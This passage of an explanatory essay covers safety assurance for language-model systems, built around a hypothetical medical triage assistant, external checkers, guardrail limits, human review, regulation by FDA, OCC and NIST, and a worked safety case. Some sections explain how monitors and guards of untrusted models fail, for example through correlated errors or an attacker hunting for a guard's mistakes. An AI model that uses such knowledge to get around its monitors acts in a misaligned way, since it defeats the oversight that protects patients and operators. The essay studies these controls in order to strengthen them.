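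In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a measure of diversity that doesn't depend on brand names. They collected 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts and used a compression program to measure how much each pair of answers had in common. Two texts that share many patterns take much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. The researchers also adjusted for how often each character appeared.

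Pairs of models whose answers differed more by this measure tended to share fewer failures on ten unrelated benchmarks, but the relationship was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22. Even the most different fifth of pairs shared more failures than expected by chance, though the excess was about half that of the least different fifth. The triage company could use this measure to choose candidate checkers, then test them on its own assistant's failures.

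What the checker sees also matters. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated a panel of three reviewers, which failed when at least two were wrong. When a fault affected the documents the reviewers retrieved, the panel's failure rate rose from 0.7% to 96.7%. The researchers chose how the faults would affect each reviewer, so these figures don't estimate how often real panels fail, but they illustrate how little three reviewers can add if they all rely on the same wrong page. Instructions can also cause shared mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another kind of automated judge, and suggests that conventions the rubric left unstated may partly explain them.

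A model judge can perform much better when it has more evidence. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a judge that inspected intermediate work on 55 software-development tasks outperformed an ordinary model judge and was as reliable as the human evaluators it was compared with. A triage checker could likewise ask the patient its own questions before seeing the assistant's recommendation. It would then not depend on the assistant's choice of questions, though it would still depend on the patient's answers.

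For some hazards, a model can provide a limited check on itself. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest repeating a calculation with a person's race or gender changed and comparing the decisions. If the assistant recommends an ambulance for a man but an antacid for a woman with the same symptoms, someone should look at the case. They call this weak evidence that the hazard is under control. The check would also miss any mistake that the assistant makes for both patients.

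They are more sceptical of guardrails inside the model, because it is hard to argue that these are independent of the model they guard. They also fear that as models improve, companies will trust them more and remove external checks.

### What a theorem about guardrails proves

A checker would have weaknesses of its own even if it shared none of the assistant's. In the preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that for some rules no checker can be perfect. They define a policy as a set B of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a program that takes a prompt and an output and always decides whether to block or pass the output. A guard is exact if it blocks everything in B and passes everything else. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a given string of text is in B.

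The theorem also assumes that the model is "full", meaning it can output any finite string, however long. Under that assumption, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. Conversely, anyone with an exact guard can decide the policy. To find out whether a string w is forbidden, they can try every combination of prompt and random choices in turn until the model produces w, which must eventually happen because the model is full. They then give the guard w and the prompt that produced it, and learn from its verdict whether w is forbidden.

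If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, a list of corrections would make it exact, and the policy would be decidable. A guard that never lets a forbidden output through must therefore block infinitely many acceptable ones.

A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on every program that would delete a patient's record when run is undecidable. If we take any program that never deletes records and add an instruction to delete one when it finishes, the new program is banned exactly when the original finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for all programs. A monitor can still enforce the ban perfectly by watching the program run and stopping it just before it deletes a record. Amer and colleagues therefore favour controlling an agent's actions over judging the text that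 requests them.

The theorem doesn't determine how often a guardrail will fail in practice. Real models have a maximum output length, so they aren't full. A finite list of all their forbidden outputs would be an exact guard, although there may be no known way to produce it.

Infinitely many mistakes can also be extremely rare. A guard that was wrong only about outputs more than a billion pages long would make infinitely many mistakes, but no patient would ever encounter one. Amer and colleagues give a more general argument. For any probability distribution over outputs and any δ greater than 0, there is a finite set of outputs with a total probability above 1 − δ. A guard that passed only the permitted outputs in that set would let no forbidden output through, and it would block a permitted one with probability less than δ. The argument shows that such a guard exists but doesn't show that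 anyone can build it. A low average error rate wouldn't protect against an attacker who looks for the guard's mistakes.

If the triage company's assistant can send only four fixed messages, any rule about which messages to forbid is decidable. The problem is that the right message depends on the patient, and two patients who type the same thing may need different advice. Amer and colleagues recommend writing rules about meaning or effect as a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and adversary. The triage claim already includes most of these elements, but it doesn't mention an adversary.

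They also warn that blocking more is not always safer. A strict filter could withhold a warning that a patient needs, and the company would never learn this from the answers the filter let through.

### Giving the model its sources

Retrieval-augmented generation can make a model's answers easier to check by restricting the material they draw on. Typically, software divides a library of documents into short passages. When a patient writes in, the software finds the passages most similar to the message and adds them to the model's prompt, with an instruction to answer only from them. If the library held the health service's guidelines, the triage company could update a guideline without retraining the model.

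Retrieval makes the model less likely to invent information, but the model can still misread what it is given. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a system that uses a series of prompts to extract the properties of materials from scientific papers, with a precision of around 90%. About one in ten extracted results was therefore wrong, even though the model had the paper. Newer models may do better, but the triage company still needs to know how often its assistant misapplies a guideline, and it can't infer that from the quality of the guideline.

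Suppose a patient writes that he has had heartburn since dinner and his jaw aches. The search matches "heartburn" and retrieves the page on indigestion. The assistant summarises the page accurately and recommends an antacid. A checker that compares the advice with the page will approve it, because every sentence has a source. Even if the search had found the page on heart attacks, the assistant would still have had to recognise that the jaw pain mattered and that the meal didn't rule out a heart attack.

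Retrieval makes some mistakes easier to find. If the assistant quotes a guideline, conventional software can check that the quotation is genuine, and a nurse can see which page it came from. The company can also test the search separately by having clinicians choose the right page for several thousand real messages and counting how often the software finds it. To test the assistant's reasoning, the company could supply the right page every time and count the remaining wrong recommendations. A separate checking model should get the patient's whole message and do its own search, so that one bad search doesn't mislead both models.

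### What human review adds

A nurse, rather than another model, could review the advice. At two minutes per consultation, reviewing a million would take about 33,000 hours a year, the full-time work of roughly 20 nurses. With that many nurses, the company might not need the assistant. Reviewing only the alarms from the filter described earlier would take about 670 hours, but 111 out of every 112 alarms would be false. If nurses corrected the advice in four-fifths of the real emergencies flagged, they would fix 144 of the year's 200 missed emergencies. The other 56 would be 36 that the nurses misjudged and 20 that the filter never flagged. This is a large improvement, but the company's claim allows only two missed emergencies a year.

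Nurses might catch fewer than four-fifths because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends. Bloomfield and Rushby say that people who supervise automated systems typically either ignore them or trust them completely. A nurse who has dismissed 100 false alarms in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false. If the assistant also explains fluently why the pain is probably reflux, she may read the patient's message with that explanation in mind.

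Experience doesn't always prevent this sort of mistake. In 1989, an engine failed on a British Midland flight and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots knew that on earlier versions of the Boeing 737 the cabin air came from the right engine, so they concluded that the right engine was at fault and shut it down. On this version the air came from the left engine, and several instruments correctly showed that the left engine was the damaged one. When it failed completely, the aircraft crashed near Kegworth and 47 people died. Bloomfield and Rushby use the crash to show how people can hold on to a mistaken picture of a situation despite evidence against it. A reviewer who starts from the assistant's diagnosis could do the same.

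The reviewer also has to be able to judge the answer. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a lay person is unlikely to be able to verify an AI doctor's explanation, so the company can't count the patient as a reviewer. A nurse has the training, but if she sees only the transcript, she has no more information than the model. She could add much more by telephoning the patient, because she could ask about the pain and hear whether he was short of breath or sounded confused.

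There is some reason to expect people to make different mistakes from models. Kohli also measured effective votes for human annotators and got 5.8 on the main set of sentence pairs, compared with 2.2 for the models. The comparison slightly favours people because the correct answer was whatever most people chose. It also doesn't show how people would do after seeing a model's verdict, which could make their mistakes more like the model's.

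The company could prevent some of this by asking nurses to record their own recommendation before seeing the assistant's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think before accepting an answer. According to Amer and colleagues, experiments show that it can reduce over-reliance, although people enjoy using the system less and some benefit more than others. They also cite a survey in which knowledge workers who had more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. The survey relied on self-reports and can't establish that confidence reduced effort.

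The triage company can measure how much the assistant's recommendations influence its own nurses. It could take past consultations in which the assistant missed an emergency, mix them with ordinary ones, and randomly assign nurses to review them with or without the assistant's recommendation. If nurses caught 90% of the emergencies on their own but only 70% with the recommendation, it would be making them miss emergencies they would otherwise catch. About 250 missed emergencies in each group would give an estimate of an 80% catch rate to within five percentage points. Nurses who know they are being tested may be unusually careful, so the company should also add a few of these cases to their normal work unannounced, as long as this doesn't make any real patient wait.

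Companies sometimes add human review mainly so that somebody will be responsible. Amer and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If a nurse has 20 seconds to review each transcript and approves advice that kills someone, the investigation will find that she approved it. Amer and colleagues argue that a reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to question the system or refuse its output, and that the companies that develop and deploy it remain responsible for those conditions. Before counting the nurse's review as a control, an assurer should therefore ask how many transcripts she reads in an hour, how often she overrules the assistant, and what happens when she does.

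## How regulators and standards treat these models

Like the triage company, makers of trains, cars and hospital equipment depend on components they can't inspect. They have long bought software without seeing its source code or knowing how its developers tested it. Engineers call this commercial off-the-shelf software (COTS) or software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP). Bloomfield and Rushby say that their approach to AI, which puts guards around a component that nobody trusts, is very similar to the methods engineers developed for this software. Those methods worked because the software had convenient properties, most of which language models lack.

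### How engineers accept software they can't inspect

Suppose a company makes an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, and buys the pump's operating system from a supplier. The company would probably first limit what the operating system does. The operating system might run the screen and keep the records, while a small program written by the company controls the motor. The company could then add a wrapper, which is code that checks everything passing between the operating system and the rest of the pump. If the operating system sends a rate above the maximum, or stops responding for half a second, the wrapper stops the motor and sounds an alarm.

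The company would also test the operating system as a black box, calling each function that the pump uses and checking the results. Then it would look at records of use. If 5,000 other devices have each run the same version for 4,000 hours without a failure, those 20 million hours support a failure rate of at most about one in 7 million hours, with 95% confidence. This bound holds only if somebody would have noticed a failure and if the pump uses the operating system much as the other devices do.

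IEC 62304, an international standard for medical software, requires manufacturers to record the version of each bought-in component, write down what they need it to do, and check the supplier's list of known bugs for any that could contribute to a hazard. Manufacturers can do all of this without the source code.

The triage company would have trouble even keeping the version number fixed. The pump maker can keep one version of its operating system for ten years. A language-model supplier may offer a dated version that stays the same for a while, but it will eventually withdraw it, and the triage company will have to switch to a model with no record of use in triage.

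An operating system also has narrow functions. A request to read the clock has a right answer, so a wrapper can check the result. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that fault tolerance (catching an error before it causes a failure) depends on well-defined requirements, because the system has to detect the error. A wrapper that can detect an excessive pump rate can't detect bad advice in an arbitrary sentence.

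The list of known bugs is of little use to the triage company either. If the pump maker reads that the system clock resets after 49 days, it can restart the pump every month. But a report that a model once told someone with a heart attack to take an antacid doesn't tell the triage company which other messages would get the same reply, or whether the supplier's latest update has fixed the problem. The model may have answered billions of questions for other customers, but most had nothing to do with triage, and usually nobody checked what happened to the person who asked.

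Limiting the component's role is the part of the SOUP approach that applies best to language models, because it doesn't require knowing how the component fails.

### Bank guidance that leaves generative AI out

Banks use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. US regulators issued guidance on checking these models in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026 with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

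The agencies divide validation, which means checking whether a model performs as expected, into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Conceptual soundness relies largely on intrinsic evidence, and the other two use extrinsic evidence. The table's last column applies this scheme to a language model, which the agencies do not do themselves.

| Part of validation | Model that predicts loan defaults | Language model that answers customers' questions |
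|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Reviewers examine the data, the assumptions and the reasons for choosing them | The supplier discloses little about the data, and nobody chose the rules the model follows |
| Outcomes analysis | The bank compares predicted defaults with actual ones | Somebody has to judge whether each answer was right |
| Ongoing monitoring | The bank watches for the two to drift apart | The bank also has to notice when the supplier changes the model |

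The guidance is fairly flexible about intrinsic evidence. The agencies accept that for some models it may be more practical to measure interpretability or compare the model with others than to evaluate its theoretical basis. They also accept that a vendor may not give a bank its code, data or methodology. The bank should still try to understand the product's design and the data behind it, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. This is close to the SOUP approach, so one might expect the agencies to apply it to language models too.

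A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies say a bank's existing risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover.

Banks can use language models despite this exclusion, for example to draft letters to customers. They don't need the agencies' permission to use a model under this guidance, and the agencies state that they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. But banks have no agreed standard for how much validation a language model needs. Even for the models it covers, the guidance contains no tolerable error rate, and each bank sets its own thresholds.

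Meanwhile, examiners have been asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, and whether they have "kill switches", according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June 2026 report based on unnamed sources. The sources said that supervisors were gathering information rather than restricting particular uses. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, the OCC also promised a formal request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

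### Limits that an examiner can test

The OCC went further on 4 November 2026, when it gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI of every kind. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, the framework creates no new requirements and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework is still a useful guide to the evidence an examiner might ask for.

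*The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes an OCC suggestion that bears directly on the problem of open-ended tasks. A bank may document what a system is for in testable terms, including which data it may use, which actions it may take alone and when it must refer a case to a person. Mayer Brown's example is a customer-service agent that may answer account questions and schedule appointments but may not waive fees or issue refunds. Under the framework, an examiner may treat anything outside the approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable.

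Limiting what an agent may do avoids having to define a good answer. Conventional software can check whether an agent issued a refund, and the result doesn't depend on who checks. But the agent can stay within its permissions and still tell a customer the wrong interest rate. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) notes that the OCC specifically warns about invented statements on fees, rates and account status, and suggests that banks limit what a system may state automatically or require verification where the consequences are larger. A refund limit is easy to test, but to find out how often its agent misstates a rate, a bank has to sample conversations and check them.

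In its examples, the OCC sorts uses into four tiers by factors such as the consequences of a decision, whether it can be reversed, and how much the system does by itself. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. Legal 500 reports that real-time credit decisions fall in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second-highest.

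Explainability is another factor, and it may require intrinsic evidence after all. US lenders must send adverse action notices telling applicants why they were turned down. The OCC considers whether someone can trace an output to a rationale that would satisfy such duties, which it says don't change when a bank uses AI. A language model can readily write a plausible reason for refusing a loan, but as with its chain of thought, the bank would need evidence that this reason produced the refusal. An old credit law could therefore do more than the new guidance to keep language models out of lending decisions. A bank could avoid the problem, though, by letting a conventional scoring model make the decision and using the language model only to explain it.

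Steptoe also notes the OCC's view that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or if a third party can modify it. The OCC has no ready equivalent to the pump maker's fixed version, so it has to ask for continuing evidence.

### A plan for critical infrastructure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to write guidance for power stations, water systems and other critical infrastructure, which have stricter needs than customer service. The concept note *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) outlines how NIST will adapt its general framework for managing AI risks. The profile will point operators to practices to consider and help them tell suppliers what they need.

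Sheh and Stanley list deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the sector's requirements. A language model meets the first requirement poorly because it normally samples its answers. An operator could remove most of the randomness, which would make failures easier to reproduce and investigate but no less frequent.

The other requirements can apply to the whole system instead of the model. Sheh and Stanley's examples include robots with redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers, the same arrangement as the aircraft and its limiter. They also mention agents that respond to cyber-attacks within tested and verified guardrails. This second case will be harder, because the same command may block an attacker or disconnect a legitimate engineer.

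Another of their examples is a diagnostic assistant that uses an AI bill of materials, a list of the components in a system, to provide rationales that people can trace and audit. Such a list would help with one part of the SOUP problem, since an operator would know which version of a model it was running, but it wouldn't explain why the model recommended shutting a valve.

The concept note contains no thresholds and doesn't exclude any type of model. NIST is still asking operators how they use AI and where existing guidance falls short, so the note is better evidence of what the sector wants than of what requirements any language model can meet.

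### When a missing route works like a ban

A company generally needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a medical device that carries more than a low risk. So while a bank may use a language model that its regulator has no method for assessing, a device that FDA has no method for assessing stays off the market. For the company, this looks much like a ban, except that the company can still try to persuade FDA that its evidence is sufficient.

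Some products don't need a regulator's permission before release. In 2024, the glucose-monitor company Dexcom added a generative AI feature that makes personalised wellness recommendations. The company said it did not have to submit the feature to the FDA first, according to MedTech Dive. The case for exempting an assistant that decides whether someone needs an ambulance would be much weaker.

In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. FDA says on the paper's web page that it is not guidance, even in draft, and doesn't communicate what evidence the agency will expect from manufacturers. DHInsights, a health technology publication, quotes the paper as saying that FDA's existing approaches for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices.

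FDA considers classifying these devices on two scales. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that one concerns the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output, and the other concerns what the device does. The triage assistant could fall anywhere on the second scale, depending on how the company builds it:

| Activity | What the triage assistant might do |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | Explain what heartburn is |
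| Directing an action | Tell the patient to call an ambulance |
| Taking an action under a clinician's supervision | Prepare an urgent appointment for a nurse to confirm |
| Fully autonomous | Book or cancel the appointment itself |

A conversation can move down this table without anyone intending it to. For example, a patient might ask what heartburn feels like, describe his own pain, and then ask whether he can go to bed. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is considering how to assess risk over realistic conversations like this, and whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes a device any less directive. FDA has reason to doubt that it does, because a patient who has just read that his symptoms sound like reflux may not see why he should talk to a doctor.

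### Examining a model like a doctor

FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to the evidence needed before a product goes on sale, borrowing from how doctors qualify. It would begin with benchmarks of clinical knowledge, analysis and safety behaviour. Clinical confirmation would follow, and Lenz lists several possible forms: running the device on past patients' messages, having clinicians judge its answers, using people trained to act as patients, operating it silently alongside normal care, or doing a prospective study. All of this is extrinsic evidence, and much of it resembles what the triage company could do anyway.

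The methods used to assess doctors apply only partly to language models. Supervised practice and periodic re-examination transfer well to a system nobody can inspect, because they don't depend on inspecting a doctor's brain. The examination itself transfers less well, because a model's success on one task is such weak evidence of success on the next. A supplier's update can also change a model substantially overnight, while a newly qualified doctor doesn't change that suddenly.

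Lenz, a medical device consultant, thinks that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. Her more serious complaint is that FDA discusses acceptance criteria but not how manufacturers should write the underlying design requirements, which she thinks should come first. FDA also asks for advice on sample sizes, which would have to be very large to detect rare, dangerous mistakes.

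The discussion paper also includes questions about device master files for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build their products. A master file is confidential information that a supplier gives directly to FDA. A customer can then refer to the file in its own application to FDA without seeing it. This could help the triage company, whose supplier might be willing to show a regulator the training records and internal test results that it won't show its customers. The file still wouldn't explain how the weights produce medical advice, because the supplier doesn't know.

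The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that manufacturers might have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own product. The best argument for this trade is that some failures only appear with real patients, so delaying release would reveal little more. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly think that recovering and learning from failures can be a sensible strategy for new technologies when some failures are acceptable. They don't think it works directly where the consequences are irreversible, as they are for a patient whose heart attack is missed. Monitoring would also have to find the failures, which often go unreported in triage.

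Lenz points out that FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. The agency may be more willing this time. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that Rick Abramson, director of FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is formal guidance. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency had received hundreds of comments by early November.

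### What FDA has cleared

FDA had cleared a product with a language model before it published the discussion paper. In June 2026 the American company UpDoc (2026) announced clearance for what it called the first medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". According to the law firm McGuireWoods, FDA had granted this clearance the previous December for a product that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their medication. FDA's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), classifies the product as a drug-dose calculator. FDA received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the product 85 days later.

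The language model's limited role helps explain the classification. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, an analysis by a medical software consultancy, describes one service that collects information from the patient in conversation and turns it into structured data, and a separate service for clinical decisions. The software calculates insulin instructions from glucose targets, a dosing algorithm and safety rules that a clinician has already set. On this reading, the model doesn't choose the dose, so FDA never had to decide whether a language model can do so safely.

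This is a SOUP argument with a language model as the bought-in component. The dosing algorithm is narrow and deterministic, so engineers can review and test it in the ordinary way. The remaining risk is that the model gives it the wrong information. For example, a clinician's rule might raise the dose by two units if the average of three morning readings is above 130. A patient reports 112, 118 and 115, which average 115, so the dose should stay the same. If the model records the second reading as 180, the average becomes about 136, and the software, applying the rule correctly, raises the dose by two units.

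According to Innolitics's (2025) digest of FDA's records, the product can also connect to a glucose monitor by Bluetooth. These readings bypass the conversation, much as the aircraft limiter has its own sensors. But a monitor can't detect that the patient skipped last night's injection or took it twice, so some of the information the software needs may still depend on how well the model interprets what the patient says.

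The same digest lists compliance with IEC 62304, cybersecurity guidance and human factors standards, which concern whether people can use a device safely. This is mostly evidence about how the manufacturer developed and tested the product. IntuitionLabs traces UpDoc to a randomised trial of a voice assistant for adjusting insulin, which Stanford researchers published in 2023, before two of them founded the company. Because the trial tested an earlier system, it is weak evidence about mistakes by the language model in the cleared one, whether or not FDA considered it.

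A device gets this kind of clearance, called a 510(k), if it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. According to Topflight Apps, a software developer, the earlier device was d-Nav, which has adjusted patients' insulin doses since 2019, and UpDoc's main addition was the language-model interface. Equivalence to d-Nav is a good reason to think that patients can follow insulin instructions from software, but it doesn't establish a numerical bound, like the one in the triage claim, on harmful failures.

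FDA also cleared a predetermined change control plan for UpDoc. FDA explains in its clearance letter that the company can make changes consistent with the plan without applying again. Such a plan partly addresses the problem of changing versions, since a manufacturer can agree in advance which changes it may make. It suits changes that the manufacturer controls. An unannounced update by a model supplier would be much harder to describe in advance, so a manufacturer would want a contract requiring notice, and its own tests in case the supplier didn't give it.

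FDA has shown interest in products where the model produces more of the clinical content. In 2026 it gave Breakthrough designations, which can speed up development and review, to two systems that draft chest X-ray reports, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. Mondaq notes that a designation is not a clearance. With both systems, a radiologist reviews the draft, so the evidence will have to include how often radiologists catch the model's mistakes.

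If the triage company wanted to sell its assistant in the United States, UpDoc would probably be little help as a precedent. No clinician sets a formula for each patient before he describes his chest pain, and the website has no monitor that can confirm what he says. The company could still apply through De Novo, FDA's route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, or seek full premarket approval if FDA judged the risk to be higher. Neither route excludes language models, but the company would have to propose its own requirements, tests and pass marks without knowing whether FDA would accept them.

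It could also copy UpDoc's design and apply for something narrower. The language model would talk to the patient and fill in a form, and a fixed table approved by clinicians would set the urgency. FDA could then assess the table much as it would any other medical software. The company would still need to show how often the model fails to record chest pain on the form when a patient describes it in words like "a bit tight since lunch".

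## Combining the evidence in a safety case

A fixed table like the one in UpDoc's design would be one control among several. Suppose the triage company begins each consultation with set questions about danger signs, such as chest pain or difficulty breathing. A clinician-approved table sends anyone who reports one of these signs to emergency care. Other patients describe their problem to the assistant in their own words. A second language model, from a different supplier, checks the same messages for signs of ten common emergencies. If it finds one that the assistant has missed, a nurse phones the patient.

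The company would have a code review, test results, a trial and figures on its nurses. Each is evidence about one part of the service, but the claim about missed emergencies concerns the whole service, so the safety case has to connect the evidence to that claim.

### From hazards to requirements

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example the company could follow, a satellite that uses a neural network to spot wildfires. Engineers identified two hazards. The emergency services might miss a fire, or they might go to one that doesn't exist. For the first, the engineers required the system to detect 95% of the active fires in its images, locate each to within 200 metres and raise the alarm within three hours of the fire starting. For the second, they allowed no more false alarms than an existing service's average of 52 a month.

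The triage company's main hazard is a missed emergency, and it already has a requirement of no more than one in 10,000. It could copy the satellite engineers and allow no more unnecessary hospital visits than its telephone nurses cause now. It also needs a limit on how long the assistant takes to give advice. The company has to meet all these requirements together, because sending everyone to hospital could eliminate missed emergencies while causing many unnecessary visits.

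### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The company runs the service silently beside its nurses for a year, in which 20,000 patients turn out to have needed emergency care. Its top claim therefore allows two misses a year. To support that claim, it offers five subclaims about missed emergencies:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of patients with an emergency report a danger sign when asked | Trial answers, matched to hospital diagnoses | Patients learn that reporting chest pain means a trip to hospital, and stop reporting it |
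| The table sends all of those patients to emergency care | Code review, and a test of every combination of answers | Someone later rewords a question without updating the table |
| When patients report no danger sign, the assistant misses 2% of the ten listed emergencies, and the second model flags five in six of those misses | Both models' verdicts on the trial messages | A supplier updates its model, or patients start using wording that misleads both models |
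| Nurses correct nine in ten of the flagged cases | Test calls to actors trained to play patients | Nurses have come to expect false alarms, or the patient doesn't answer |
| When patients report no danger sign, the assistant misses 10% of all other emergencies | The trial's 200 such cases | Next year's cases include conditions that never came up in the trial |

The last subclaim rests on the assistant alone. The set questions didn't catch these patients, and the second model isn't looking for what they have. Multiplying through gives the expected number of misses:

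| Emergencies in a year | Number | Controls | Still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient reports a danger sign | 18,000 | Table | 0 |
| One of the ten listed emergencies, no danger sign reported | 1,800 | Assistant, second model, nurse | 9 |
| Any other emergency, no danger sign reported | 200 | Assistant alone | 20 |
| Total | 20,000 | | 29 |

In the second row, the assistant misses 36 emergencies, the second model flags 30 of them, and nurses correct 27. The third row contains 1% of the emergencies but 69% of the misses.

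So the safety case fails, because the service misses about one emergency in 690 and the company promised to miss no more than one in 10,000. The company still learned from the case where to put its effort. A better second model could save at most nine patients a year unless it also looked for more conditions.

The case also shows how much the outside controls reduce the reliability required of the assistant. If the company somehow eliminated the misses in the second row, the assistant could miss two of the 200 patients in the third. It would then need to be right on 99% of those cases, instead of 99.99% of all emergencies. Showing this with a failure-free test would take 300 cases instead of 30,000, so clinicians would have far fewer to read. Collecting the cases would still take 18 months, because only 200 of them arrive each year, compared with 20,000 emergencies.

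The company could add questions, redesign the service or ask the health service to accept a weaker claim. Feakins and colleagues explain the principle that British safety regulation applies to that last decision. Whoever is responsible for a risk should reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. They then record the residual risk and either accept it or spend more on reducing it. If the telephone nurses currently miss 60 emergencies a year, a figure of 29 might be a good reason to go ahead, but it would still be wrong to describe the result as one in 10,000.

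### Looking for reasons the case is wrong

People who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. Habli and colleagues cite the review of the Royal Air Force's loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 as showing how safety cases can become a paper exercise. They also report critics' complaint that little robust evidence shows safety cases work as a way of regulating.

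Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in assurance. Their method, Assurance 2.0, tries to counter them with defeaters, which are explicit doubts that anyone can attach to any part of the argument. The third column of the first table gives examples. Before the case is finished, its authors must refute each defeater or accept it as a residual risk. They keep the refuted ones on record so that later reviewers with the same doubt can see how they answered it.

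Bloomfield and Rushby also expect each step to be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. The triage argument is deductive only because its third group, "any other", ensures that the three groups include every emergency. Every condition that nobody thought of therefore falls into the third group, which has the weakest control.

Assurance 2.0 separates what somebody measured from the more useful claim they want to draw from it. The company measured that the second model flagged 30 of 36 misses. It wants to claim that the model will flag five in six of next year's misses. With only 36 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 70%, which would raise the expected number of unflagged misses from six to 11. The company also has to argue that next year's patients will write like this year's.

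Some evidence is almost as likely when a claim is false as when it is true. Suppose the company wants to know whether its assistant misses 1% of vaguely described emergencies or 10%. Passing a test of 50 textbook descriptions hardly helps, since an assistant with either miss rate would probably recognize them all. Recognizing the emergency in all of 50 vague messages from real patients is much better evidence. An assistant that misses 1% would do this about 60% of the time, and one that misses 10% about 0.5% of the time, so the result is about 117 times as likely at the lower miss rate.

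The case should end with two judgements: how safe the service is, and how confident its authors are in that figure. Doubts accumulate on the way up. If five subclaims must all be true and the company is 95% confident in each, it can be sure of only

1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75,

or 75% confidence in the conclusion. This holds whether or not the doubts are independent. For 95% at the top, it would need 99% for each subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend conservative combination of this kind. They think a second, diverse component probably makes a system considerably safer, but adds less to confidence, because nobody can assume that the two fail independently.

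### Taking no credit for the model

In their 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby go further and call "aligning" opaque AI systems an intractable problem. They expect training to suppress bad outputs only imperfectly, because a language model has huge numbers of individually rare defects. They would therefore base the safety case on the external checks, and they likewise want regulators to assess the deployed system instead of the model. Their recommendations include requiring external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk uses, and requiring suppliers to provide interfaces through which application developers can get assurance evidence and attach their own checks. Such interfaces would help the triage company, which currently has to take whatever its supplier offers.

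The table is the best support for this view, because engineers can test every combination of answers and the result still holds if the language model changes. If the company gave the assistant no credit, the first row of the calculation wouldn't change. The third row would go from 20 misses to 200, and the company would have to add a control or stop offering the service to those patients. Bloomfield and Rushby would probably say the method was working as it should.

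Bloomfield and Rushby's approach depends on having a competent checker, and they say a guard is appropriate when an answer is hard to construct but easier to check. An airline can check a cancellation against its database. In triage, a checker can't tell whether the assistant was right to recommend an antacid without deciding whether the patient needs an ambulance, which is the assistant's own job. Bloomfield and Rushby call for research on AI-based checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". If the company had a triage checker like that, it could use the checker to do the triage.

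They concede that when a system is little more than a language model doing office work, such as research or correspondence, a correct result is not easy to specify or check for. This is a large concession, because such uses are among the most common.

### York's BIG argument

In their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, Habli and colleagues at the University of York try to connect claims about the model with claims about everything around it. An ethical argument sits at the top and rests on a safety argument for each system, which rests on arguments about the models inside that system. When a purpose-specific model builds on a general-purpose one, its AMLAS argument can be linked to the argument for the general-purpose model.

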